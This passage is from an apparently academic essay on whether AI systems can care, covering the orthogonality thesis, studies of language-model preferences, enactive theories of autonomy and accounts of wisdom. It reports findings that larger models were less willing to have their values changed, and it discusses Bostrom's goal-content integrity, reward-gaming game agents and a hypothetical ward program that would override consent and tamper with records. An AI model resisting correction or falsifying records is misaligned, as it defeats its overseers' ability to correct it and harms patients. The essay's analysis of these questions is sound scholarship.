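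Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accepted the thesis for this narrow, instrumental kind of intelligence. They rejected it for general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A machine that far surpassed us in every kind of thinking should be able to do this too, so it is unclear why it would carry on counting.

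Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replied that a superintelligence might have the ability but no motive to use it. For a machine that wants only paperclips, changing its goal will usually be a bad idea by its own standards, because it would get fewer paperclips. It might write excellent papers on ethics without being motivated to act on them.

Dung's reply is convincing for a system like the treatment program, whose values consist of three numbers. A person who gives up counting sand can usually judge it against other things she already wants, such as seeing her friends or being useful. The program has no other values to judge its goals by. But the reply is weaker for a system with many vague and conflicting values, because some of those values may give it a reason to give up others. Dung noted that people do revise their goals, and suggested that humans and machines may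 differ in this respect.

Peter Railton, whose argument Dung also discussed, thought that learning to respond to moral considerations might be bound up with learning to respond to evidence and other features of the world. If so, it might be hard to remove one ability without damaging the other. Dung again answered that moral understanding doesn't guarantee moral motivation. This is enough to defend the thesis, which is about what is possible, but it doesn't fully answer Railton, who was talking about what a learning system is likely to become if nobody interferes.

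A more ambitious objection derives motivation from morality. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. Then a superintelligent machine would know what is right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41% towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung answered that the link tells us when to describe someone as making a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, defenders of the link can say that it didn't really make the judgement, but the link wouldn't have prevented the killing.

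*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that somebody could give a machine an arbitrary final goal, but denies that the machine could reason towards that goal without some sort of value system. A paperclip-making machine does have to decide how much steel and electricity are worth. But it can calculate those values from how many paperclips they help it make, just as the treatment program calculates the value of each drug from the values of the three outcomes. The objection works only if the machine must also have some value that doesn't come from its goal.

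Dung also pointed to reinforcement learning, in which programmers choose a rule that assigns rewards and the system learns to collect them. Under almost any rule, more training makes the system better at collecting rewards. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly because doing so scored points. Dung thought it was still an open question whether programmers could train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence no matter which rewards they chose. If learning those abilities required certain goals, that would count against the thesis.

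### Kort's recipe

Barry Kort, who in 1986 had said that automated advisers need value systems, explained two years later how he would build one. Readers of AIList were arguing about free will in May 1988, and one of them had asked what it would amount to in a machine. Kort's answer appeared in AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #95* (1988):

1. Give the machine a value system for ranking the outcomes it expects from different actions.
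2. Let it choose at random between options of equal value.
3. Let the value system learn from experience.
4. Start it off with a desire to survive and a desire to build accurate maps and models of the world.

Kort believed that the machine would then behave just like a sentient being with free will. The first two steps add nothing to the treatment program except a way of breaking ties. The third step adds more, because the machine's values could then change without anyone rewriting them. The survival part of the fourth may be unnecessary if Bostrom is right that almost any long-term goal gives a machine a reason to survive.

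Gilbert Cockton, who worked at a research centre in Glasgow, dismissed all of this. "Before you put your value system on Silicon, put it on paper," he wrote, arguing that if you can't write something down you can't program it. He also made fun of the random choices. He thought forcing a decision was a habit of Western capitalist society, and that a more human machine would stall, pray, write to an agony aunt or ask its mum. Kort replied that his machine could always announce that it was in a dilemma and didn't know what to do. He had also tried putting his value system on paper a few years earlier, and the result was a book-length document that very few people wanted to read.

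Cockton's challenge was a good one in 1988, when knowledge engineers wrote everything down as rules. It has less force now that developers train language models on human writing. A model can pick up a tendency to prefer kindness to cruelty even though nobody has managed to define either. But it is still unclear whose values these are. In the companion issue, AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #96* (1988), one contributor said that you can write "moral" programs even in BASIC, but they will have your value system, not their own. Marty Brilliant of AT&T replied that nobody had given him his values; he had learned them. He thought a machine would have to derive its values from its own experience and be able to question its basic assumptions.

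Kort had asked why we repair machines that misbehave but punish people. John Nagle answered that a machine that responds to punishment could be useful, because robots in the real world "need mechanisms that implement fear and pain to survive". He was building the hardware and software for such robots and expected to demonstrate them in about a year.

Nagle was probably right that a robot needs some way to detect damage and avoid it in future, but a signal can do this whether or not the robot feels pain. If the robot burns its gripper on a stove and never touches the stove again, it may have felt pain, or it may only have recorded a large negative number.

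### The chess computer and the dog

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) of the University of Michigan rejected the starting point of this approach, that problem-solving is the mark of an intelligent creature. Most people would call a dog intelligent but not a chess computer, even though the computer can beat almost everyone at chess. Covrigaru and Lindsay suggested that the computer lacks autonomy.

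The chess computer is trying to win, so the problem can't be that it has no goal. They also didn't think that an autonomous system has to invent its goals. Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema is making her own choice even if both options were there already. The chess computer lacks the right kind of goals. Only one of its goals isn't a step towards something else, so it "has a one-track mind".

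An autonomous system also needs goals that it never finishes. A son asked to wash the dishes is done when the sink is empty, but a maid told to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboard is never done, because people keep using them. Covrigaru and Lindsay called the maid's kind of goal "homeostatic". They listed ten features that make a system seem autonomous, including a life that is long compared with its tasks, the ability to cope with a changing environment, and selective attention.

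The chess computer does badly on both Legg and Hutter's measure and Covrigaru and Lindsay's standard. Legg and Hutter would improve it by teaching it to do well at other things, while Covrigaru and Lindsay would give it several goals and let it choose between them. The second change is closer to caring, because a creature with several standing goals has to give something up whenever it chooses.

It still isn't close enough. The robot nursemaid that Beaudoin and Sloman described has many of the ten features, since it looks after several babies indefinitely and decides which problem to deal with first, but we can describe all this without supposing that the babies matter to it. Covrigaru and Lindsay might not disagree, because they thought that autonomy was "in the eye of the beholder" and were trying to say what makes us see it. They explained why people feel differently about dogs and chess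 computers, but people could feel the same way about a well-designed robot as they do about a dog, even if nothing mattered to the robot.

### What caring adds to a goal

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to distinguish caring about something from merely wanting it. In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), he described a person who cares about something as invested in it, so that she gains when it does well and loses when it suffers. Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* reports that Frankfurt thought a desire has "no inherent persistence" and can be momentary, whereas someone who cares necessarily thinks of himself as having a future. In his later work, Frankfurt emphasised our attitudes to our own desires. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love* quotes him as saying that the difference between caring and not caring is whether one is committed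 to the desire.

Take a woman who cares about her garden. Her interest in it differs from a passing wish for an ice cream in ways that suggest four tests:

- She still wants the garden to do well next month, without anyone reminding her.
- She gives things up for it, such as a dry coat or a Sunday morning in bed.
- When frost kills the roses, she is upset, and she plants something hardier or covers them next time.
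- She is glad that she cares about it, and would refuse a pill that made her lose interest.

These tests are a reconstruction from Frankfurt's account, and none is reliable by itself. A thermostat can keep the same goal for years without caring about it. A smoker may spend a fortune on cigarettes and be miserable without them, but wish he didn't want them. By Frankfurt's standard he doesn't care about smoking, however strong the desire is. A dog presumably has no views about its own desires, so it fails the last test, yet it seems obvious that being hurt matters to the dog. Frankfurt was describing how persons care, which requires more than having outcomes matter to you.

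The last test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose the treatment program can predict, before anyone reverses its values, what it would do afterward. It would recommend drug C, worth 2.2 by its present values, instead of drug A, worth 6.8, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom called this goal-content integrity and thought that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would have such a reason, with some exceptions. The program "endorses" its goal only in the sense that changing it would lead to a result worth 4.6 points less by its present values. The gardener may well make the same calculation, but she can also ask whether gardening deserves so much of her life.

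### The preferences of language models

Researchers have to infer a language model's preferences from its answers, because it has no list of values to read. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

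They then looked for a set of values that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average value m and a spread s, because a model may answer differently on different occasions. The probability that it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is

P = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve. If the averages are equal, P is 50%. If they differ by 1 and each squared spread is 0.5, P is about 84%. The better these values predict the model's other choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

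Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a holiday, a holiday to a bicycle, and a bicycle to a parrot. Choosing between each pair by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. These models also valued a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible results. When a situation was likely to lead to good outcomes, the models tended to value it accordingly, as if it were a means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the values fairly well from the models' internal activations.

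Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on their method, presents this as a fundamental challenge to the assumption that models merely reflect biases in their training data. But a preference can be coherent and still come entirely from the training data. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values grew more alike as the models got larger, which they thought was probably because developers train them on much of the same text. Brilliant would have pointed out that people's values also have a source.

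Coherent preferences are still some way from caring, and the experiments bear on the four tests to very different degrees.

The researchers sampled the answers independently, so the results show that a model answers consistently, but not that it goes on wanting anything between questions. Something can be consistent without wanting anything. The method can also hide some kinds of instability. If a model always chooses the first option, swapping the order gives each outcome half the wins, so the model looks indifferent when it is actually responding to the order. This can't explain away the main result, because the larger models were more decisive across different versions of a question, but it means that a weak preference in the data may not be a preference.

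The preferences also seem to depend on the form of the question. The researchers calculated from forced choices involving different numbers of people that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Yet they noted that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. They took this to mean that the forced choices reveal hidden values. They may be right, but a model with no settled view might also give one kind of answer when it can only say "A" or "B" and another when it can explain itself. We can't tell from the numbers alone which answer would guide the model if it had to allocate ambulances.

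Sofroniew and colleagues found another source of instability. Steering the emotion vectors in Claude changed which tasks it said it preferred. People's preferences also change with their moods, but we expect what they care about to stay the same.

There is hardly any evidence on whether models would give something up for what they value, because they lose nothing by choosing "A". The closest evidence comes from a test in which the models answered freely, though they lost nothing there either. One question asked which painting they would save if a museum were on fire. The largest models named the outcome they had valued most highly in just over 60% of cases. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but in a large minority of cases the model's free answer still disagreed with its measured values.

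The study didn't test what happens after failure, since the models compared outcomes but never learned that one they disliked had happened. Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail scenario is more relevant, because the "desperate" vector responded to the threat of failure and could affect the model's behavior. But the model showed no sign of a lasting mood, whereas the gardener is still sorry about her roses while she does other things.

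Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models endorse their own preferences. They asked models to evaluate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had flipped, to see whether the models objected more strongly when the original preference was stronger. Larger models objected more, and were less willing overall to have their values changed. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes.

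This may not show commitment in Frankfurt's sense, because the treatment program would also reject a reversal of its values, since the resulting outcomes would score lower on its current ones. The models may also object for a more ordinary reason. If a model strongly prefers a cured disease to a famine, a future in which it prefers famines sounds dangerous, and almost any sensible adviser would say so, even about someone else's values. To separate these explanations, researchers could use strong preferences that make no difference to anyone, such as one between two colours, and see whether the models still object to losing them.

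A better test of caring would also require the model to give something up. Researchers could give it a long task with a limited budget and let it use some of that budget on an outcome that matches its stated preference. Weeks later, they could repeat the task without mentioning the outcome and check whether the model still used some of its budget that way. If it stopped as soon as the question was worded differently, that would count against caring. If it continued, we would know that it had a stable goal, but the treatment program would also continue as long as its scores favored that outcome.

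## Whether only a system that can perish can care

The treatment program has nothing to lose, however stable its goals are. If every patient on the ward died tonight, it would still be running in the morning, because the hospital pays for its electricity and replaces its worn-out parts whatever it recommends. Some philosophers and biologists think nothing matters to it for this reason, since they argue that things can matter only to a system that has to act to go on existing. Haugeland also thought that caring requires something at stake, but he meant a person's sense of who she is. The stake here is continued existence, which is more basic and which even a bacterium has.

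### From metabolism to concern

The argument owes most to Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas started from metabolism. Fuel passes through a car engine, but the engine stays the same metal. An animal rebuilds itself out of its food, so over time much of the matter in its body changes while the pattern persists. The pattern lasts only as long as the animal keeps taking in more matter. Jonas concluded that an organism has needs, and a stake in its own future, in a way that an engine doesn't. He thought scientists who attributed purposes to self-guiding torpedoes had confused serving a purpose with having one.

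The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later called this self-production "autopoiesis". A cell's membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions keep the cell alive, and those reactions produce the parts that repair the membrane. But self-production by itself is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps producing itself or dies. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) added "adaptivity", the ability to register that things are getting better or worse and respond in time.

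Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) combined these ideas in *The Enactive Approach*. They call a system autonomous if it is both "operationally closed" and precarious. A system is operationally closed if its processes form a network in which each depends on others and helps keep others going, though the network can still need things from outside, as a plant needs the sun. It is precarious if each process would stop or run down without the rest of the network. An autonomous system that is also adaptive has a point of view from which some events are good and others bad. Di Paolo and Thompson call behaviour guided by this point of view "sense-making", and they think it is the most basic form of cognition.

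### A bacterium and a thermostat

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims straight for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the sugar concentration around it with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has risen, it tumbles less often, so on the whole it drifts towards the sugar. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. An engineer could draw much the same feedback diagram for both.

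If somebody wires a thermostat backwards, the people in the room are uncomfortable but the thermostat is undamaged. The treatment program likewise kept working perfectly after somebody reversed its values. But a bacterium that swam away from sugar would eventually run out of energy to swim. Swimming towards sugar is right for the bacterium because of how it stays alive, whereas 20 degrees is right for the thermostat only because somebody chose it.

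There is some evidence that the swimming depends on metabolism. Di Paolo and Thompson report that hungry and full bacteria often follow sugar differently, although researchers assumed for decades that they didn't. Some species ignore a chemical they can't digest, even if it triggers the same sensors as one they can. If researchers stop a bacterium from digesting one food, it stops swimming towards that food but still swims towards others. But in 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use. This doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, since people also drink diet cola, which has almost no calories, but it does mean that a bacterium's behaviour can be more like a thermostat's than the example suggests.

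A programmer can write a number that counts down and call it hunger, but electricity from outside keeps the number in memory and keeps the program running even when the number reaches zero. Di Paolo and Thompson compare models of autonomy to a computer model of a river, which isn't a river. They think full autonomy may require a material system whose parts would run down without one another, and they note that computers don't typically work like this. If caring requires such a system, present computers have no concerns of their own.

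The weakest step comes earlier, in the move from what is good *for* a system to what matters *to* it. Sunlight is good for an oak tree by the oak's own standard and not just by ours, and Jonas and his successors are right that nothing similar is true of an engine and its oil. But most people would hesitate to say that an oak minds the shade. The argument explains well how a thing can have interests, but it doesn't show that having interests is enough for caring about them, and it hasn't yet shown that a system without interests couldn't care about something else.

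### Robots with something to lose

An engineer might read the argument as instructions. John Nagle said in 1988 that robots would need something like fear and pain to survive, but he treated survival as a practical requirement. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, wanted survival to be the source of a robot's motivation. They objected that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out the question "whose goals?", and their references include Legg and Hutter's paper. They proposed that an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself through homeostasis, which means keeping conditions inside the body within the range that sustains life.

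Antonio Damasio, whose patients kept choosing from the bad decks of cards, and the neuroscientist Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such a robot could detect a cut in its "skin" that threatened what was underneath, and repair it. A metal robot has little reason to monitor itself so closely. Man and Damasio hoped that a vulnerable robot would discover its own basic goals and find new ways to protect itself, so that nobody would have to program a response to every danger.

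Three years later, they and Hartmut Neven of Google published a test that used a program instead of a soft robot. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. After every hundred images, the network can "ingest" a digit or reject it. It first tries out the altered rate on the images it has just seen, and ingests the digit only if the new rate would have made it more accurate.

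The researchers then swapped labels during training, so that every picture of a zero might suddenly count as a nine. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did best. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse, and this remained true up to about ten swaps in each pass through the training data. At 500 swaps a pass, or one every hundred digits, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, but the self-regulating one kept learning. A third network, which changed its learning rate at random, soon became erratic.

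Man and colleagues think this shows the advantage of having "skin in the game", but it may only show the advantage of adjusting the learning rate. Trying a new rate on recent images is useful whether or not the rate comes from a digit, and they didn't compare their network with one that simply tests several rates and keeps the best. They acknowledged that they hadn't compared it with standard methods such as ADAM, which adjusts the size of its steps automatically, and that they had used only two fairly simple sets of images.

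The design also seems to put the network in little danger. In the published pseudocode, a network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 and ingests it gets the effect of an 8, so it isn't harmed by the mistake the way an animal is when it mistakes a poisonous berry for a good one. Bad choices can still leave the network with a poor learning rate. This is a more real consequence than in earlier programs, which only had to keep an arbitrary number within a range. But a network with a very poor learning rate keeps running and misreading digits until a researcher switches it off. The network isn't precarious by Di Paolo and Thompson's standard, so the experiment doesn't test whether precariousness produces caring.

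### Ranking minds by what they can care about

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) proposed definitions of care and intelligence that apply to any machine, whatever it is made of. The group included Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and scholars of Buddhism. They define stress as the gap between how things are for a system and how they would be at best, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find ways to relieve it.

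Doctor and colleagues would rank minds by how far their largest goals can extend in space and time. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it, with a little memory and foresight. A dog has a wider range, but it probably can't care about an event a hundred miles away in two months. People can care about what happens after their own deaths. They call this range a "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another. They stress that it covers what a creature can care about, which may be far beyond its reach.

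The ranking makes sense of some odd cases in biology. Cells in a developing limb exchange electrical signals and together build the right number of fingers, a goal that no single cell could have. When a cell loses these connections, it may go back to dividing for itself and treat the rest of the body as its surroundings, which is one way to describe cancer.

The ranking is too broad to measure caring in this article's sense, though. Doctor and colleagues say that goal-directedness needs no high-level self-awareness, only the kind of feedback that engineers study. By that standard, a thermostat has a little stress whenever the room is cold. Bostrom's paperclip machine would rank extremely high, because it plans how to use every piece of metal for the next million years. The ranking usefully measures how far a system's goals extend, but it doesn't measure whether anything matters to the system.

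Doctor and colleagues would probably reply that no sharp line separates us from the thermostat, and that we should ask how much a system cares and about what. This is reasonable for the creatures between bacteria and people, since each evolved from something slightly different. It's less convincing for the paperclip machine, which has no such history and could get its enormous goal from a single line of code.

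### Life and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently given the best-known defence of the view that life matters to minds, but he is mainly concerned with consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He introduces his positive case with Jonas's remark that an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

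On Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions. It uses predictions about the outside world to work out what is there, and predictions about the body to keep things like blood oxygen where they need to be. Seth thinks this explains why a visual experience has shapes and positions while a mood is mostly good or bad. Each cell also has to work to stay alive. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. He adds that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which he doubts.

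In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, comes from Levin's field and calls it very unlikely that we can set convincing limits on what a conscious thing could be made of. Seth acknowledges in his prize-winning essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that he has no knock-down argument and holds a minority view. The magazine that published the essay also ran a companion piece with a firmer title, Gardels's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026).

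None of this settles whether machines can care. If Seth is right and caring requires feeling, today's computers don't care, but the claim that caring requires feeling needs its own defence. Di Paolo and Thompson can describe sugar as good for a bacterium without deciding whether the bacterium feels anything. It also seems possible to be conscious and care about very little. Damasio's patient Elliot saw and heard as well as anyone, but talked about the ruin of his life as if it hardly concerned him.

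Masi (2024) argues in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* that a body may make a machine more competent with words without explaining why they should mean anything to it. He thinks that plausibly takes conscious experience. One could say the same about vulnerability. A soft robot that repairs its skin has a better reason than a metal one to keep track of cuts, but we would still need to know why the cuts bother it.

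### A failing battery

Suppose a hospital has a cleaning robot that returns to its charging station when its battery is low. The battery is wearing out, so the robot has to return more and more often. Does it have a stake in reaching the charging station?

The robot comes close to meeting the definition. It can charge only if it moves to the station, and it can move only if it charges, so if the cycle breaks, both processes stop. But the cycle doesn't make or repair the wheels, the circuits or the battery. A robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again as soon as somebody plugs it in. Di Paolo and Thompson could say that the robot's activity is precarious but the robot isn't.

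Being able to start again can't be the whole difference, because some bacteria form spores that survive for years without food, and clinics freeze human embryos. The spore differs from the robot because a bacterium built the spore and will rebuild itself from it when conditions improve. So a better candidate would be a robot that had to find materials, replace its own failing parts and make the tools to do so. It would meet most of the definition, and it would be strange to reject it merely because it contained metal.

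Software makes the case harder. An AI agent might have to earn enough money each month to rent the computers it runs on, or be deleted. Its work pays for the computers that let it keep working, so it has a cycle like the robot's, but it can't wait in a cupboard as the robot can. Yet if somebody keeps a copy, deletion may not harm it. It would be odd if a backup in another building, which the agent didn't know about, determined whether anything mattered to it.

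Science News explains Man and Damasio's reasoning by saying that a robot doesn't need feelings if people keep it in good condition. That may be true of robots, but it can't be a general rule about caring. A newborn baby depends on other people for food and warmth, and a patient on a ventilator depends on a machine for every breath, yet neither cares any less as a result. Their cells still maintain themselves, but if that is what matters, the argument no longer rests on whether the whole creature has to fend for itself, and it is less clear why having to look for a charger should affect whether a robot can care.

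### Caring about somebody else

Even if vulnerability made a machine care about itself, a hospital would want it to care about the patients. Man and colleagues acknowledged this problem at the end of their paper, asking, "Robots optimized for self-preservation – what could possibly go wrong?" Man and Damasio had suggested two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", with a compulsory link between the robot's feelings and other people's.

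The hospital could try something cruder and wire the treatment program so that each death on the ward destroys one of its processors. The program would then have a stake in keeping the old man alive, but essentially only to protect its own hardware. That stake would also give it a reason to turn away anyone who is likely to die, to keep giving him injections after he has said "no more needles", and to tamper with the death records if it could.

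Doctor and colleagues give a more interesting account of how care can extend from oneself to others. A creature already has sensors for its own stress and ways of reducing it, so it only has to turn some of the sensors outwards. In their example, an injury sends calcium through the tiny channels that join neighbouring cells. Nothing in the signal identifies which cell was injured, so the neighbour responds as if it had been hurt itself. They also draw on Buddhism to argue that if there is no single, lasting self that has to survive, there is no good reason to give one's own stress special attention, and care can extend to everyone.

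This is a plausible account of how concern for others might have developed, but sensing another's stress isn't enough to produce concern, since a con man also needs to know how anxious his victim is. Something also has to make the creature want the other's stress to go down. In the cells, this happens because the injury spreads to both of them. People don't share their blood chemistry with strangers, so they need some other reason to help.

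The argument from Buddhism also makes it harder to see why concern for oneself should come first. If the self is a construction with no special claim to attention, a designer could presumably skip the selfish stage and build a machine that responds to everyone's stress from the start. Doctor and colleagues could reply that the machine needs the selfish stage to learn what stress is. But Edelson's point applies here, since a machine might learn about stress from a model of people who have it.

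In one sense, concern must involve a self, because it has to be somebody's concern. A father's fear for his daughter is his own, but it isn't about him, and he may run into traffic to save her. In a presidential column, the Association for Psychological Science called for more attention to the intelligence of caregivers, who raise children able to reject their values. Evolution may explain why parents care this way through the survival of their genes, which often requires parents to sacrifice a good deal. The old man with pneumonia also cares about things other than staying alive. He wants to go home and is willing to die sooner to do it.

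Defenders of the enactive view can reply that Di Paolo and Thompson wrote of an organism's "flourishing" as well as its continued existence, and allowed that a human body includes more than its chemistry. On this view, a father's identity might depend on his daughter as a cell depends on its membrane. But if a system can have a stake in things that don't keep it alive, it isn't obvious that it must be able to die in order to care. Harry Frankfurt's gardener loses something when frost kills her roses, and she would still lose it if she were immortal. Mortality may still be necessary for a creature to start caring about roses in the first place.

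### Competence with nothing to lose

Di Paolo and Thompson accept that people solve abstract problems, but they say that this narrower kind of cognition presupposes sense-making. If they mean that a system without needs can't solve hard problems, they are wrong. Seth mentions AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without having to feed or defend itself. Language models do far more, also without having to be threatened.

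Some researchers close to the enactive tradition accept this. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) say that practical progress has made some classic arguments about the limits of AI obsolete, but they still don't think that language models understand anything. They explain the models' competence by saying that human language is full of patterns, which a model can learn and rearrange in ways that make sense to us. On this view, the models are competent partly because the people who wrote the text had something at stake.

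That may be right about conversation, but it doesn't show that a system must be vulnerable to perform well. A system can solve a problem with competence borrowed from people. Not all competence is borrowed from human writing, either, since a chess program can become stronger than any person by playing against itself. Its designers supplied the rules and the aim of winning, but its training didn't draw on any player's fear of losing.

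The narrower claim that a system performs better when it is built around its own needs could still be true. People currently choose what these systems work on and repair their hardware, whereas bacteria have sustained themselves for more than three billion years. A system that had to keep itself running for decades in unforeseen conditions might benefit from such a design, which is roughly what Man and colleagues hoped to show with their swapped digits, but it might do just as well with good sensors and a maintenance schedule.

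The other way to keep the link is to include it in the definition of "cognition" or "intelligence". Di Paolo and Thompson say that a system is cognitive when the norm of its own continued existence and flourishing governs its behaviour. No achievement by a machine can count against a definition, but this one awkwardly implies that a bacterium following sugar is cognitive and AlphaFold isn't.

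## How wisdom differs from intelligence

A program can be brilliant at predicting the shapes of proteins without needing anything, but nobody would ask it whether a dying man should go home. Barry Kort thought in 1986 that "artificial wisdom" was a long way behind artificial intelligence, though he didn't explain what was missing.

### Aristotle on cleverness

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described cleverness as the ability to find and do whatever leads to a goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is good, but if the goal is bad it is "mere smartness", in W. D. Ross's translation. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goal. Aristotle thought people get the right goal from a good character, so he concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

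The hospital's treatment program remained just as clever when somebody reversed its values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about this kind of intelligence, so Aristotle could have accepted it and still denied that wisdom is compatible with every goal. His view therefore answers the 1986 question fairly directly, since it implies that a system without values could be extremely clever but not wise.

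Aristotle might not have accepted a table of good values as wisdom. He thought that obeying the law unwillingly or unknowingly doesn't make people just, because a just person chooses just acts for their own sake. He also thought that intellect alone doesn't move anyone to act, and that a good choice requires the right desire as well as true reasoning. In his view, then, a wise person must want what is good as well as know what it is.

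Aristotle distinguished skill from wisdom by comparing deliberate mistakes with unintended ones. In a skill, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who can't help it. A sculptor who deliberately spoils a statue, for example, could have got it right. But someone who deliberately ruins his friend's marriage is no wiser than someone who does it by mistake, and is probably less wise.

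Wisdom also takes experience, because it deals with particular cases. Aristotle observed that young people become good mathematicians, but nobody expects them to be practically wise. If you know that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light, you will do less for your health than someone who only knows that chicken is good for you.

### What people mean by "wise"

The Greek word Aristotle was describing might not match ours. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Yale, studied what Americans mean by "intelligent", "creative" and "wise" without giving them definitions.

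Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, first asked 97 professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to list what an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their field does. He also asked 17 other adults from New Haven about such people in general. Each group listed more than 100 behaviours. Larger samples from the same populations then rated how characteristic each behaviour was of each ideal, on a scale from 1 to 9. Only about a third of the professors he wrote to returned the ratings, so the samples may be unrepresentative.

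Sternberg then correlated the ratings across behaviours:

| Group | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Business professors | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Philosophy professors | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Physics professors | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Other adults | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A high figure in the first column means that behaviours typical of an intelligent person are mostly typical of a wise one too. It doesn't mean that intelligent people are usually wise. Every group except the philosophers thought wisdom and intelligence were the most similar pair. The business professors apparently thought that creative behaviour tended to be unwise.

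To find out what these ideals contain, Sternberg gave 40 Yale students the 40 behaviours most typical of each one and asked them to sort into piles the behaviours likely to occur together in the same person. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling turned the piles into a map for each ideal, with behaviours that often shared a pile placed close together. The main axis for wisdom ran from reasoning ability to what Sternberg called "sagacity". The behaviour furthest out at the sagacity end was "displays concern for others". No similar behaviour was prominent on the map for intelligence.

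These students seem to agree with Aristotle that a wise person reasons well and cares about people. But they were describing an ideal. If you asked people to describe the ideal surgeon, many would mention kindness, but a surgeon can remove an appendix well without being kind.

Sternberg also had 30 adults rate themselves on the behaviours, and he measured how closely their self-ratings matched the ideals. People who resembled the intelligent ideal did better on a nonverbal intelligence test (r = 0.48). Resemblance to the wise ideal was unrelated to scores on that test (r = −0.01) but was associated with better scores on tests of social intelligence. The sample was small, and people may not be good judges of their own wisdom. By contrast, in another experiment, 40 adults read short letters of recommendation for imaginary people, and their ratings of each person's intelligence and wisdom correlated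 at 0.94. So people may hardly separate the two qualities when they read about a stranger, even if having one does not mean having the other. In 1986 Sternberg published a companion essay, "Intelligence, Wisdom, and Creativity: Three Is Better Than One".

### The Berlin dilemmas

Psychologists who wanted to measure wisdom directly had to find tasks that require it. At the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, Paul Baltes and his colleagues gave people difficult life problems and recorded them thinking aloud. In one problem, a friend calls to say that he can't go on and has decided to kill himself. In another, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away.

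Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, defined wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life, and gave five criteria for scoring the answers:

- factual knowledge about life, including human nature and how people change as they get older
- practical knowledge, such as how to give advice or handle a conflict
- awareness of context, including a person's family, culture and stage of life
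- tolerance of other people's values and priorities
- recognising uncertainty and knowing how to deal with it

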